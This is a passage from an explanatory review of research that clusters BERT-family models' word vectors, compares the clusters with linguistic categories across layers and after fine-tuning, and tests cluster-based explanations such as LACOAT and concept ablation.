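In Sajjad and colleagues' study, 52.8% of BERT-cased's clusters matched no category. Some unmatched clusters mix categories. One of Dalvi and colleagues' examples contains several verb forms, and another contains singular and plural nouns for foods and plants. Sajjad and colleagues found a cluster of places and related adjectives, like *France* and *French*, and another of verbs about thinking.

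Other unmatched clusters share an obvious property that none of the category sets has a label for, such as being compound words. Some clusters made no sense to the researchers, but these are probably a minority, at least in the final layer, where annotators judged 87.1% of a sample of clusters meaningful.

The coarse tags show roughly how many unmatched clusters mix closely related tags. For BERT-cased, merging the tags reduced the unmatched share from 52.8% to 38.5%, so about 27% of the unmatched clusters had failed to match only because the tags were too fine. Across the seven models, this proportion ranges from 21% for XLNet to 34% for mBERT.

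Sajjad and colleagues also counted how many part-of-speech tags are needed to cover 90% of a cluster's words. They cite the counts in a passage about the unmatched clusters, as evidence that combinations of three categories can explain most clusters. However, the counts may not include the unmatched clusters, because each number in the table is a percentage of all clusters and the last column repeats the overall match rates.

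| Model | One tag | Two | Three | Four to six | Total | Matched any category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLNet | 17 | 12 | 9 | 4 | 42 | 43.6 |
| BERT-cased | 13 | 11 | 14 | 9 | 47 | 47.2 |
| RoBERTa | 18 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 50 | 50.1 |
| BERT-uncased | 16 | 12 | 13 | 7 | 48 | 50.4 |
| ALBERT | 17 | 13 | 15 | 7 | 52 | 51.6 |
| mBERT | 26 | 20 | 14 | 5 | 65 | 66.0 |
| XLM-R | 24 | 23 | 18 | 5 | 70 | 72.4 |

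The totals are within 2.4 points of the overall match rates in all seven models, and rounding could account for the differences. The totals also seem too low to describe every cluster. Six tags, such as those for singular, plural and proper nouns, adjectives and two verb forms, would cover most of the content words in a newspaper, so it would be odd if more than half of BERT's clusters needed seven or more.

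The most likely explanation is that the researchers counted tags only for clusters that had already matched some category. If so, the counts show that clusters matching a category such as a suffix or a WordNet class often contain two or three parts of speech, but not what the unmatched clusters contain.

Clusters that match an existing category can also represent new concepts. BERT has separate clusters for percentages and for sums of money, and both match the tag for cardinal numbers, which does not distinguish between them.

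### How much the match rates can prove

Neither Dalvi and colleagues nor Sajjad and colleagues report how many clusters would match a category by chance. Chance matches are most likely for small clusters, such as *good* and *great*, and for broad categories. Suppose 70% of the word types in a sample were nouns, including proper nouns, which made up 40% of the sample. Five word types drawn at random would all be nouns 17% of the time, but all proper nouns only 1% of the time. With 25 word types, at least 90% would be nouns about 0.9% of the time, and the chance of at least 90% being proper nouns would be negligible.

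Sajjad and colleagues' clusters average about 250 tokens, but the sample has ten tokens of each word. If a word's tokens mostly fall in the same cluster, which is likely in the lower layers, a typical cluster has only about 25 different words. Chance would then explain few of the matches between typical clusters and grammatical or dictionary categories, but it could explain a good number of the matches for the smallest clusters, especially when the tags are coarse.

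Shuffling the tags among the word types while keeping the clusters fixed could show how many clusters match by chance, much like Hewitt and Liang's control task for probes. If 50% of clusters matched the real tags and 5% matched the shuffled ones, chance would explain little of the result. If 30% matched the shuffled tags, the result would be far less impressive.

The taggers could also have inflated the grammatical matches, because they were based on BERT too. If BERT's vector for *running* in "running costs" is close to its vectors for ordinary verbs, a tagger that relies on BERT may wrongly tag the word as a verb, and the cluster will look purer than it would to a linguist. The taggers were accurate on standard test sentences, with F1 scores between 94.9 and 96.9, but the news text contains newer names and may have been harder to tag. Clustering the words of the hand-tagged training sentences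 would avoid the problem. The part-of-speech data has 36,557 of these sentences, which should easily supply the roughly 200,000 tokens the method can handle.

The same taggers are good evidence that BERT can encode a set of categories even when few of its clusters match them. Only 8.7% of the clusters in BERT's final layer matched a CCG supertag, but the BERT-based supertagger had an F1 score of 94.9. Some of that performance may come from the tagger's own training. However, Sajjad and colleagues cite earlier work with probes, which leave BERT unchanged, and those probes predicted chunks and supertags best from layers 7 and 8.

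A tagger can therefore find information in the vectors that doesn't determine how they cluster. *Shares* begins a noun phrase in "shares fell" and continues one in "technology shares fell", so its chunk tag changes while its meaning and part of speech stay the same. A cluster that keeps the two tokens together will contain both tags. Supertags are also at a disadvantage because there are 1,272 of them, or about 165 tokens per tag in Dalvi and colleagues' sample. Many will be much rarer than that, and a rare tag can't fill a cluster of average size.

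Because the clusters matched syntactic categories poorly, Sajjad and colleagues conclude that the models do not encode the same syntactic hierarchy as these tag sets. This is a reasonable claim about which vectors are close together when there are 1,000 clusters, but it doesn't imply that BERT can't distinguish the syntactic categories.

The choice of words to cluster can lower the match rates for dictionary categories. LIWC's lists consist of common words, so a cluster of rare surnames is very unlikely to match one. In Dalvi and colleagues' sample, 1.5% of the final-layer clusters matched LIWC and 3.9% matched WordNet. Sajjad and colleagues, who kept more common words and averaged over all layers, found 5% to 16% for LIWC and 11% to 21% for WordNet. Comparing both samples at the same layer would show how much of the gap comes from the vocabulary.

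## How the groupings change with layer depth and fine-tuning

In pre-trained BERT, clusters that match spelling and dictionary categories are most common in the lower layers, and those that match grammatical categories are most common in the middle and upper layers. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on one labelled task, changes the upper layers most. After BERT was fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative, few grammatical clusters remained in its final layers, and many clusters there contained only words from positive sentences or only words from negative ones. These patterns are fairly consistent across models, but it is less clear whether each layer performs a separate stage of analysis.

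### From spelling to grammar in pre-trained BERT

Dalvi and colleagues compared layers without further annotation by counting how many clusters in the embedding layer and in each of the 12 layers above it matched predefined categories.

| Categories | How matches change with depth |
|---|---|
| Letter sequences | most in the embedding layer, then a steady fall |
| Suffixes | peak in the lower-middle layers, then a fall |
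| WordNet and LIWC | high in the embedding layer, falling after the middle layers |
| Parts of speech, semantic tags, chunks and CCG supertags | few in the lower layers, most in the middle and upper layers |
| Casing | fewest in the lower layers, rising with depth |
| First word of a sentence | none in the embedding layer, mostly in the last layers |

The letter-sequence clusters come from splitting words into pieces. Later layers mix in information from the rest of the sentence, so a piece shared by two words has less influence on the distance between them. Suffix clusters persist through more layers, probably because suffixes have a grammatical role. Dalvi and colleagues point out that the letters *ome* have no linguistic meaning, whereas *-ful* turns a noun into an adjective.

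The ending *-s* shows how clusters based on a suffix could give way to clusters based on grammar. It marks both plural nouns (*dogs*) and third-person verbs (*barks*), so a low-layer cluster of words ending in *-s* mixes two parts of speech. *Delving into BERT Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, a post about a 2021 paper, reports that BERT tends to encode noun number and verb tense in the separate token for *s*, and that its higher layers clearly separate the two uses. The nouns can then join plurals without the suffix, such as *children*, in a cluster based on part of speech.

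Clusters based on meaning appear early too. In layers 1 to 3, Dalvi and colleagues found clusters that matched LIWC's lists for biology, social life, emotion, space and work. These included groups of words for family relations and for directions in space. A model can group such words with little context, since *aunt* means a relative in almost any sentence.

The late appearance of first-word clusters surprised Dalvi and colleagues, because the embedding layer adds a vector for each word's position. But the position information in a vector doesn't necessarily determine how it is clustered. In the embedding layer, *Police* at the start of a sentence differs from *Police* in the middle of one only in its position vector, while *Police* and *Yesterday* at the start of a sentence have the same position vector but different word vectors. If the word vectors vary more than the position vectors,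 Ward's criterion will group the two tokens of *Police* regardless of position.

It is harder to explain why the clusters form near the top, since the same post describes most positional information as fading through BERT's layers. These clusters may reflect capitalisation more than position. To recover a masked word at the start of a sentence, BERT-cased must predict a capitalised form, so whether a word comes first matters more to its predictions than whether it comes seventh or eighth. If this is right, BERT-uncased, which has no capitals to predict, should have fewer first-word clusters.

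### How the other models differ

Dalvi and colleagues repeated the analysis with RoBERTa and XLNet and found the same broad shift from spelling to grammar. In both models, suffix matches fell steadily with depth, without BERT's peak in the lower-middle layers. First-word matches rose with every layer until the last few. Both models also had substantially more grammatical matches than BERT, but fewer matches with WordNet and LIWC.

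The models differ most clearly in the last layers, where grammatical matches dropped sharply in XLNet. Sajjad and colleagues found the same drop in XLNet and in mBERT, while BERT kept much of its grammatical grouping to the end. In most of their seven models, grammatical matches were highest around layers 8 to 10.

Both teams attribute the changes in the last layers to the training objective. These layers feed the model's predictions, so their clusters may reflect distinctions that help with prediction but have no name in linguistics. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and mBERT were both trained to predict masked words and only mBERT showed the large drop. The difference may be due more to mBERT's training on about a hundred languages, or to chance differences between training runs.

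ALBERT's layers varied much less, and its last layers still matched every set of categories to some extent. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to its shared parameters. Each ALBERT layer applies the same operation to the previous layer's output, which leaves less room for layers to specialise.

### What the layer curves leave out

For each set of categories, both teams plot the number of matches in each layer divided by the highest number in any layer, so every curve peaks at 1. The curves show which layer has the most matches, but not how many there are. In mBERT, for example, parts of speech peaked at 389 clusters and LIWC at 65, but the two peaks are equally high on the graph.

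Comparing the heights of two curves can therefore be misleading. In BERT's final layer, WordNet matched 39 clusters and the first-word category matched 35, even though the first-word curve is high there and the WordNet curve has been falling for several layers.

Another problem with the WordNet and LIWC curves is that these resources ignore context. LIWC would list *heart* as a body word both in "heart surgery" and in "the heart of the city". The embedding layer also ignores the surrounding words, so its vectors for the two tokens are almost the same, and its clusters easily agree with the labels. In a higher layer, the second token might join *centre* and *core*. That group would be sensible, but it might not match LIWC, which would still count *heart* as a body word. Sajjad and colleagues attribute the fall in WordNet and LIWC matches with depth to this lack of context.

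BERT's upper layers may represent a word's meaning in its sentence more accurately than the dictionary label does, so the fall in WordNet matches doesn't show that they lose word meaning. Repeating the test on text in which people have marked the sense of each word in context could distinguish the two explanations. If matches still fell with depth, the upper layers would be grouping words less by meaning.

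In their abstract, Dalvi and colleagues summarise the trend as shallow lexical concepts in the lower layers and semantic relations in the higher ones. This fits the results for semantic tags, which a tagger assigned in context, but not those for WordNet or LIWC. In the main text, they place both lexical and meaning-related knowledge in the lower layers, which is closer to the results.

The number of different words in a cluster may also change with depth. If the higher layers scatter a word's tokens across clusters, each cluster will contain more distinct words than in the embedding layer, and fewer clusters will match a category by chance. This would lower all the curves with depth, so the real rise in grammatical matches would be larger than it appears, and part of the fall in dictionary matches would come from having fewer chance matches.

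Several of the rising curves may reflect the same change. The curves for casing, parts of speech and semantic tags have similar shapes, and a single new cluster of surnames can add a match to all three. Counting the clusters of names separately in each layer would show how much of the rise in grammatical matches comes from names.

### Do BERT's layers form a pipeline?

The idea that BERT works from simple to complex analysis is older than the clustering studies. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) compared BERT's layers with the stages of a traditional language-processing program. Such a program tags parts of speech, then works out sentence structure, and later determines who did what to whom and which phrases refer to the same thing.

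Tenney and colleagues left BERT unchanged and trained probes for eight tasks. For each task, they trained one probe on the embedding layer, another on the embedding layer and layer 1, and so on to the top. The gain from layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = score with layers 0 to ℓ − score with layers 0 to ℓ − 1,

and the task's expected layer is the average layer number, weighted by these gains:

expected layer = Σ ℓΔ_ℓ / Σ Δ_ℓ, summed from layer 1 to the last.

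Suppose a probe scores 80 with the embedding layer alone, and layer 1 adds 10 points, layer 2 adds 4 and layer 10 adds 2. The expected layer is (1 × 10 + 2 × 4 + 10 × 2) / 16 = 2.4. The calculation leaves out the 80 points from the embedding layer, and it is hard to tell from an average of 2.4 that layer 10 added anything.

The researchers also trained a probe that could draw on all layers at once, and averaged the layer numbers using the weight it learned for each layer. On both measures, parts of speech came earliest in the 24-layer BERT-large, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing). BERT-base had broadly the same order. Syntactic information was concentrated in a few layers, while semantic information was spread over many.

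However, the two measures give different results for depth. For many tasks, the largest gains came in layers 1 to 7, but the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think the early gains come from easy cases that a probe can guess from shallow statistics.

The order also held only on average. In the sentence "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled *toronto* as a place. They changed this to an organisation, the sports team, only after labelling *toronto* as the target of the verb, so a decision about sentence structure came before the correct decision about the name. Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory.

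The clusters seem to contradict this order because clustering and probing measure different things. Part-of-speech matches peak in the middle and upper layers, yet the probes got 89% of part-of-speech tags right with the embedding layer alone. Most of the information was therefore available from the start, but at that stage spelling and word meaning had more influence on the distances between vectors, which determine the clusters. The results on meaning are easier to reconcile. WordNet concerns the meanings of single words, while semantic roles and coreference concern relations within a sentence, so WordNet matches can peak early and the others late.

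The best-developed objection concerns the examples that researchers use to compare tasks. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original findings on BERT-base but disputed the interpretation. They looked at context length, the distance between the first and last words involved in a prediction, such as the length of a name or the distance between two grammatically linked words. Several tasks had higher expected layers when the data included longer examples.

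Differences in example length can reverse the apparent order of two tasks. When Slobodkin and colleagues compared examples of similar length, grammatical links had a lower expected layer than names in every length range. But when they compared only long links (nine or more positions) with fairly short names (three to five), the links had the higher expected layer. A researcher with only that data would wrongly conclude that BERT identifies names first.

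Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different orders of seven tasks by varying the mix of lengths in each task. This is a serious problem for any exact ranking, but they could not produce the other 96% of the 5,040 possible orders. The seven tasks also didn't include part-of-speech tagging, so the experiment doesn't challenge its place at the start of the order.

In *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, Niu, Lu and Penn (2022) re-examined the probing evidence for surface knowledge in the lower layers, syntax in the middle and meaning at the top. They concluded that this ordering "lacks conclusive empirical support". Using GridLoc, their own probe, which also accounts for a word's position, the stage of training and the random seed, they found stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth. They still think BERT's structure has a linguistic basis, but doubt that layers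 alone can explain it.

The clustering studies avoid some of these problems because they train no probe, but the choice of examples also affects their results. A part-of-speech curve from a sample full of surnames may peak at a different layer from one based mainly on verbs. It is safest to conclude only that grammatical grouping becomes more prominent with depth in these samples, not that BERT finishes analysing grammar before it starts analysing meaning.

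### Evidence from other methods and newer models

Studies that avoid the expected-layer measure give some support to a layered organisation. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, examined the words BERT predicts for a masked position at each layer. Their results agreed with the locations probing studies had reported. They also found that syntactic and semantic information appears at different layers for words of different syntactic categories. A single peak for "syntax" therefore averages over words that may behave differently.

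Dalvi and colleagues say their results are in line with Mamou, Le and colleagues' *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (2020), which found that linguistic structure emerges with depth. A manifold here is the shape formed by all the vectors of one category, such as all the verbs. Sajjad and colleagues describe the analysis as measuring how much information about such categories the model stores per unit.

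This is useful support because manifold analysis doesn't depend on Ward's criterion or the choice of 1,000 clusters. But like probing, it begins with known categories, so it provides little evidence about concepts that existing schemes lack.

The most relevant study of newer models is *Echoes of BERT* (Li and Subramani, 2025), which probed 25 models layer by layer on eight linguistic tasks in English. They ranged from BERT and GPT-2 to the 2024 models Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5. The study found that the hierarchical organisation reported for the early models persists in the later ones.

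Clusters in the newer models may not follow the same path. In Llama, Gemma and Qwen, a word's vector depends only on that word and the text before it, so *2.4* has the same vector in "2.4 percent" and "2.4 million" if the preceding text is the same. The distinction between percentages and money would then have to come from earlier text, such as a currency symbol, or form at the next word.

### What survives fine-tuning

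Fine-tuning is a more direct way to test how the training objective shapes the clusters, because researchers can compare the same model before and after. Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT on three tasks:

- sentiment analysis, which is to decide whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
- hate-speech detection
- natural language inference, which is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

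The researchers ran each task's training text through the original (base) model and the fine-tuned one, and grouped each layer's vectors into 600 clusters. Two clusters matched if they shared at least 95% of their words, and only clusters with more than five word types counted.

After sentiment training, the overlap was highest in the lower layers and fell to almost nothing at the top. In the embedding layer, 52% of clusters matched for BERT, 46% for XLM-R and 38% for ALBERT. Durrani and colleagues suggest that the lower layers keep general knowledge of language while the higher layers learn the task. In XLM-R, some clusters from higher layers of the base model appeared in lower layers of the fine-tuned model.

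The 52% for BERT's embedding layer is surprisingly low. This layer does little more than look up stored vectors and add them, and fine-tuning usually changes a model's parameters only slightly, so more of its clusters should survive. The clustering method is a likely reason for the low figure. Ward clustering never undoes a merge, so a tiny change in one distance can alter an early merge and the later merges that build on it. The 95% threshold is also strict, since a cluster of 20 words fails to match if just two of its words move.

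An appendix to the paper also suggests this. It reports an overlap of up to 40% for layers up to the fifth and less than 10% for higher layers, and refers to a figure that compares each base model with itself. These numbers probably describe pairs of different layers in the same model. If so, even neighbouring upper layers share few clusters before any fine-tuning, and almost any change to the vectors would produce some of the low overlap there.

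Durrani and colleagues conclude that all layers change substantially during fine-tuning. The trend with depth is credible, but the overlap figures can't establish how large the changes are. That would require knowing the overlap when nothing important has changed, which one could measure, for example, by adding slight random noise to the base model's vectors and clustering them again.

### Grammar after fine-tuning

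Comparing the clusters with grammatical categories gives stronger evidence, because a cluster can gain or lose a few words and still consist of verbs. After sentiment training, BERT's lower and middle layers kept their part-of-speech clusters, but the share of such clusters fell below 5% in the final layers. Across all layers, it fell from 17.6% to 11.2% in BERT and from 20.6% to 15.1% in XLM-R. The shares for the other categories also fell.

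| Model | Semantic tags, before and after (%) | Chunks, before and after (%) | CCG supertags, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 23.5 → 17.0 | 27.3 → 21.4 | 20.6 → 15.1 |
| XLM-R | 22.6 → 18.0 | 22.1 → 19.9 | 17.9 → 15.2 |
| ALBERT | 27.3 → 5.3 | 32.6 → 8.2 | 25.6 → 4.1 |

These percentages are not comparable with those from the news text, where Dalvi and colleagues found that only 6.3% of the clusters in BERT's final layer matched a chunk tag, even with a looser threshold. One probable reason is that Durrani and colleagues kept articles and other closed-class words, since they list determiners among the categories their clusters matched. Words such as *the*, *a* and *every* usually begin a noun phrase, so a cluster of them easily matches a chunk tag.

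To check that the task causes the decline, Durrani and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT to tag parts of speech. Close to 84% of the clusters in the final layers then matched a part of speech, compared with at most 23% in any layer of the base model. The top six layers changed most.

The 84% figure is partly circular, because the part-of-speech labels came from another BERT model trained on the same kind of data. It is still a valuable check on the method, because a model that has learned to separate parts of speech should have clusters that match them, and the procedure found those clusters. The near absence of such clusters after sentiment training is therefore unlikely to be a failure of the clustering.

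Durrani and colleagues conclude that parts of speech matter for predicting masked words but are not critically important for sentiment. The clusters don't quite show this, because information can remain in the vectors after it stops determining the clusters. Suppose that, before fine-tuning, the squared distance between *actor* in a positive review and *actor* in a negative review is 1, and the squared distance between *actor* and *acts* in the same positive review is 4. Fine-tuning then moves the positive and negative reviews 5 units apart in a new direction and changes nothing else. The squared distance between the two tokens of *actor* rises to 1 + 5² = 26, while the one between *actor* and *acts* stays at 4. The clustering will now merge a noun with a verb before it merges the two nouns, although the model has lost no grammatical information.

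Earlier probing studies disagree about how much information fine-tuning removes. Durrani and colleagues cite 2020 studies by Merchant and colleagues and by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning changes the upper layers without making the model forget linguistic phenomena on a large scale. However, a 2021 study by Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi found a decline in the final layers. One could look for hidden grammatical structure by removing the direction that separates positive from negative sentences and clustering the vectors again. If the part-of-speech clusters came back, that would mean fine-tuning had only hidden them.

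### Clusters tied to one class

To find out what replaced the grammatical clusters, Durrani and colleagues compared the clusters with the task's labels. They called a cluster positive if at least 95% of its tokens came from sentences labelled positive, negative if at least 95% came from sentences labelled negative, and neutral otherwise. Each token gets its sentence's label, so *film* counts as positive in a favourable review and negative in an unfavourable one.

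In the base models, every cluster was neutral. After fine-tuning, clusters in the upper layers became strongly positive or negative. Chance can't explain this. If half the tokens came from each class, a random group of 20 would reach the threshold about 0.004% of the time, and a random group of six, the smallest that could count, about 3% of the time. Models trained to detect hate speech developed similar clusters, including one that consisted of racial slurs.

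Negative clusters dominated the last two layers of BERT, while positive ones were more common in ALBERT. To check whether this reflected a bias in the models' predictions, Durrani and colleagues had each model classify 37,000 random sentences. BERT labelled 69.5% of them negative, XLM-R 67.4% and ALBERT 64.4%. BERT's higher rate and ALBERT's lower one weakly fit this explanation, but three models are too few to establish a relationship, and ALBERT still labelled most sentences negative despite its many positive clusters.

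It is also unclear how much the final-layer clusters can influence a prediction. A BERT classifier usually uses only the vector of the marker at the start of the text, so the final-layer vectors of the other words don't affect its prediction. Clusters in the layer below could affect it, since the final layer combines those vectors into the marker's vector. Durrani and colleagues tested how the words themselves influence predictions by adding them to other sentences, which is a separate question from whether the positions of their vectors matter.

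No clusters tied to one class appeared for natural language inference, which Durrani and colleagues attribute to the nature of the task. A word such as *dreadful* is a good clue to a review's sentiment, and a slur is a good clue to hate speech, but individual words rarely show how two sentences are related. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is making music" but contradicts "Nobody is playing an instrument", so *guitar* appears in examples of two different classes.

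The model may still represent the relation in a form that this analysis can't detect. Durrani and colleagues suggest that detecting it would require comparing clusters from the two sentences, or clustering phrases instead of words. The 95% threshold may also contribute. A cluster that follows the model's own judgements can be 95% pure only if those judgements are almost always correct, and inference is the harder task. Using the model's predictions instead of the correct labels would avoid this problem.

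### Why ALBERT changes most

ALBERT differed from BERT and XLM-R in every comparison. After sentiment training, its clusters overlapped with those of the base model only in the first two or three layers, and its part-of-speech clusters survived only in the first two. Clusters tied to one class appeared from layer 3 onwards. Its matches with CCG supertags fell by 84% over the whole model, compared with 27% for BERT and 15% for XLM-R.

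Durrani and colleagues suggest that this is because ALBERT's layers share their parameters. Fine-tuning can change BERT's upper layers and leave the lower ones nearly unchanged, but in ALBERT any change that helps at layer 12 also applies at layer 1. The effect should grow with depth, because each layer applies the altered parameters to vectors that earlier layers have already altered. This would explain why only the first two or three layers still resemble the base model.

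The parameter-sharing explanation fits the results well, but ALBERT and BERT differ in other ways, and the overlap was lower for ALBERT even in the embedding layer, which is not repeated. A researcher could isolate the effect of sharing by giving each of ALBERT's layers its own copy of the shared parameters before fine-tuning, so that the model starts out identical but each layer can change separately. If the lower layers then kept their grammatical clusters, parameter sharing would be the cause.

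## Whether the clusters bear on the model's predictions

After fine-tuning, many clusters in a model's upper layers contain only words from sentences of one class, but the model may not use those clusters to choose a class. To test whether it does, Durrani and colleagues added words from a cluster to the text, and later studies removed a cluster's direction from the vectors. Either change can reverse a large share of predictions, but the experiments mostly can't separate the effect of a particular concept from that of its class.

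### Adding words from a cluster

Durrani and colleagues took clusters that consisted almost entirely of words from negative film reviews. They put each word in front of sentences that the model had classified as positive, and counted how often the prediction changed:

flipping rate = changed predictions / (words in the cluster × sentences).

With 20 words and 100 sentences, there are 2,000 altered sentences, and a rate of 43.4% means that 868 predictions changed. The researchers did the same with positive words and negative sentences. They measured every cluster's rate on a small held-out set, then reported the average rate of the top five clusters for each class on the test set. These are the results for clusters from the final layer:

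| Model | Positive to negative (%) | Negative to positive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| XLM-R | 43.0 | 33.7 |
| ALBERT | 77.2 | 70.9 |

Durrani and colleagues conclude that the models are fragile and rely heavily on single words, ALBERT most of all. The figures support this, although they cover only the most effective clusters. Some of the changed predictions may also be sensible, since "negative" is a defensible reading of a mildly favourable sentence with *dreadful* added to the front.

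The test doesn't show that the cluster caused the change. One could find words like *dreadful* without clustering, by counting which words occur mostly in negative reviews. Durrani and colleagues report no control with negative words from outside the clusters, so the flipping rates could come entirely from the words' ordinary meaning.

The test also changes words, but a cluster consists of vectors, which depend on each word's context. The vector for *film* in an unfavourable review may belong to a negative cluster. When researchers put *film* in front of a favourable sentence, its vector changes and may belong to a different cluster.

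A better test would compare two sets of words that are equally common in negative reviews, one from negative clusters and one from neutral clusters. If both sets reversed the same number of predictions, cluster membership would add no information beyond the word counts. The test should also include neutral words, because adding any word to the start of a sentence might change a few predictions.

### How LACOAT explains a prediction

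*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* presents LACOAT (latent concept attribution), which uses clusters to explain individual predictions. It works in four steps.

1. **Find the clusters.** LACOAT groups vectors from the task's training text by Ward's criterion, into 400 clusters for film reviews. It drops words that occur fewer than five times and keeps at most 20 occurrences of each remaining word. It also treats the marker at the start of each text as a word, and keeps every occurrence of it.
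2. **Find the words that mattered.** A technique called integrated gradients moves the input from vectors of zeros to its actual values in 500 small steps, and adds up how much each word contributes to the change in the model's output. LACOAT keeps the highest-scoring words until they account for half the total. If five words score 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, it keeps two.
3. **Match those words to clusters.** A logistic regression assigns each word's vector to one of the clusters from the training text.
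4. **Put the explanation into words.** ChatGPT receives the sentence and examples from the cluster, and describes what they have in common.

The researchers didn't tell ChatGPT the model's prediction. When they tried including it, ChatGPT wrote an explanation that fitted the predicted label even when the label was wrong.

The matching step is unreliable in the final layer. For film reviews, the logistic regression assigned 68% of held-out tokens from BERT's final layer to the right cluster, compared with 100% in the embedding layer. For 94% of the final-layer tokens, the right cluster was among the five most probable. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to final-layer clusters lying close together. About a third of final-layer explanations could therefore describe a neighbouring cluster.

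For film reviews, the most important token in the final layer is usually the marker. A list of identical markers would be uninformative, so LACOAT shows five random training sentences whose markers belong to the same cluster.

In one example, BERT classified a negative sentence containing the word *laughing* as positive. LACOAT matched it to a cluster of mixed opinions, including one sentence with the phrase "manages to charm" and another with "never quite lives up to its promise". ChatGPT found no clear relation between them. The researchers then replaced *laughing* with *kidding*, and BERT correctly classified the new sentence as negative. LACOAT now matched it to a different cluster, whose sentences ChatGPT described as criticisms. (An appendix gives the new prediction as positive, which doesn't fit the rest of the example.)

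A mixed cluster could be a useful warning that a prediction is unreliable. But the change of cluster is weak evidence that the model used either cluster. The marker's final-layer vector determines both the prediction and the cluster, so a change large enough to reverse the prediction will often move the vector to another cluster too.

In another example, RoBERTa classified a harmless comment containing religious terms as toxic. LACOAT matched it to a cluster that included many insults, and ChatGPT described both the comment and the cluster as concerning religion and culture. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate religion with toxicity. One could test this by replacing the religious terms and running the model again. LACOAT may be most useful for suggesting such tests, because a cluster can suggest a test even if it didn't cause the prediction.

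### What people made of the explanations

Four annotators assessed LACOAT's explanations for 50 predictions, of which 28 were correct and 22 incorrect. An appendix gives the number as 100, but the published answers add up to 50.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the cluster related to the input? | 48 yes, 2 no |
| Does the cluster help you understand the prediction? | 44 helps, 6 neutral, 0 hinders |
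| Does ChatGPT's explanation help? | 17 helps, 29 neutral, 4 hinders |
| Does the explanation describe the cluster accurately? | 22 yes, 28 no |
| Is the explanation relevant to the task? | 23 yes, 27 no |

The annotators found the clusters far more helpful than ChatGPT's descriptions of them. The descriptions helped with 16 of the 28 correct predictions but only one of the 22 incorrect ones, which are presumably the ones people most want explained. Kappa, again measured against the consolidated answers, ranged from 0.35 to 0.80.

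These answers show that the clusters seemed relevant to people who already knew the prediction, not that the model used the clusters. A cluster of favourable reviews will seem to explain almost any positive prediction, so the researchers should also have shown annotators a different cluster from the same class. If annotators found that cluster helpful just as often, the original cluster would add little to the explanation.

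The four annotators also compared LACOAT with integrated gradients alone and with Cockatiel, another concept-based method, on 100 predictions. By their average ratings, LACOAT was at least as useful as both alternatives in 89% of cases. That figure includes ties, so if the annotators had rated all three methods equally every time, each would have scored 100%. LACOAT's explanations covered three layers, while the others covered one each.

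Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, used a stricter test. They asked 14 annotators to guess the model's predictions for 19 film-review sentences from word clouds alone. The annotators saw neither the sentences nor the predictions, so a cluster could not seem informative merely because it fitted what they already knew. Their guesses were right 54% of the time with LACOAT's clusters and 78% of the time with the researchers' own method, when chance would give about 50%.

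The poor result for LACOAT may not apply to its final-layer clusters. For BERT and RoBERTa, Garg and colleagues took their clusters from layer 8. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* reports that only 12% of BERT's clusters and 35% of RoBERTa's in that layer have at least 90% of their tokens from one class, compared with 78% and 95% in the final layer. Final-layer clusters should therefore make the prediction easier to guess, although they might reveal little beyond the class.

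### Removing a concept from a vector

Concept ablation directly tests whether a model's output depends on a concept. Researchers remove the concept's direction from a vector, let the model continue from the altered vector and see how much its output changes.

LACOAT's version averages the vectors in a cluster to get v, and subtracts v from the marker's final-layer vector, h:

h′ = h − v.

For comparison, the researchers subtracted five random vectors of the same length as v and averaged the results. The table gives the figures for RoBERTa.

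| Task | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy without the cluster's mean (%) | Predictions changed by the cluster's mean (%) | Predictions changed by random vectors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 96.31 | 55.91 | 43.98 | 0.14 |
| Toxic comments | 91.55 | 51.78 | 46.44 | 0.13 |
| Natural language inference | 87.69 | 82.08 | 8.83 | 0.55 |

Later studies replaced subtraction with orthogonal projection, which removes only the part of h that points along v. Garg and colleagues used it because they considered it more targeted, and so did Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*. The formula is

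h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v,

where h·v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two vectors, and ‖v‖² is the squared length of v.

Suppose each vector has two numbers, the first for sentiment and the second for subject, and a positive cluster has its mean at v = (2, 0). For a favourable review at h = (3, 4), h·v is 6 and ‖v‖² is 4, so projection subtracts 1.5 times v. This leaves (0, 4), which removes the sentiment and keeps the subject. Subtracting v itself leaves (1, 4), which is still positive. For a milder review at (1, 4), projection again leaves (0, 4), but subtracting v leaves (−1, 4), which is negative. Subtracting v can therefore remove too little or too much sentiment, depending on how far the review's vector extends along v.

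Projection always removes the entire component along v, but it removes the concept cleanly only if v represents the concept and nothing else. A cluster's mean also contains whatever its members share with all other vectors. Ethayarajh found that the vectors in a layer point in broadly similar directions, so this shared part can be large.

Suppose the first number is the same for every text and the second represents sentiment. A favourable review is at h = (10, 1), and the direction to remove is v = (10, 2), which has a larger positive sentiment value. Projection leaves about (0.19, −0.96), which has no component along v but has changed from positive to negative sentiment.

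Something similar may have happened in one of Garg and colleagues' experiments. After they removed directions found by their own method from RoBERTa's vectors, a probe classified only 6% of film reviews correctly. With two classes, the probe should have been right about half the time if the removal had erased sentiment. The 6% accuracy means that the vectors still contained information about sentiment, but the probe gave most reviews the opposite label.

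### Concept or class?

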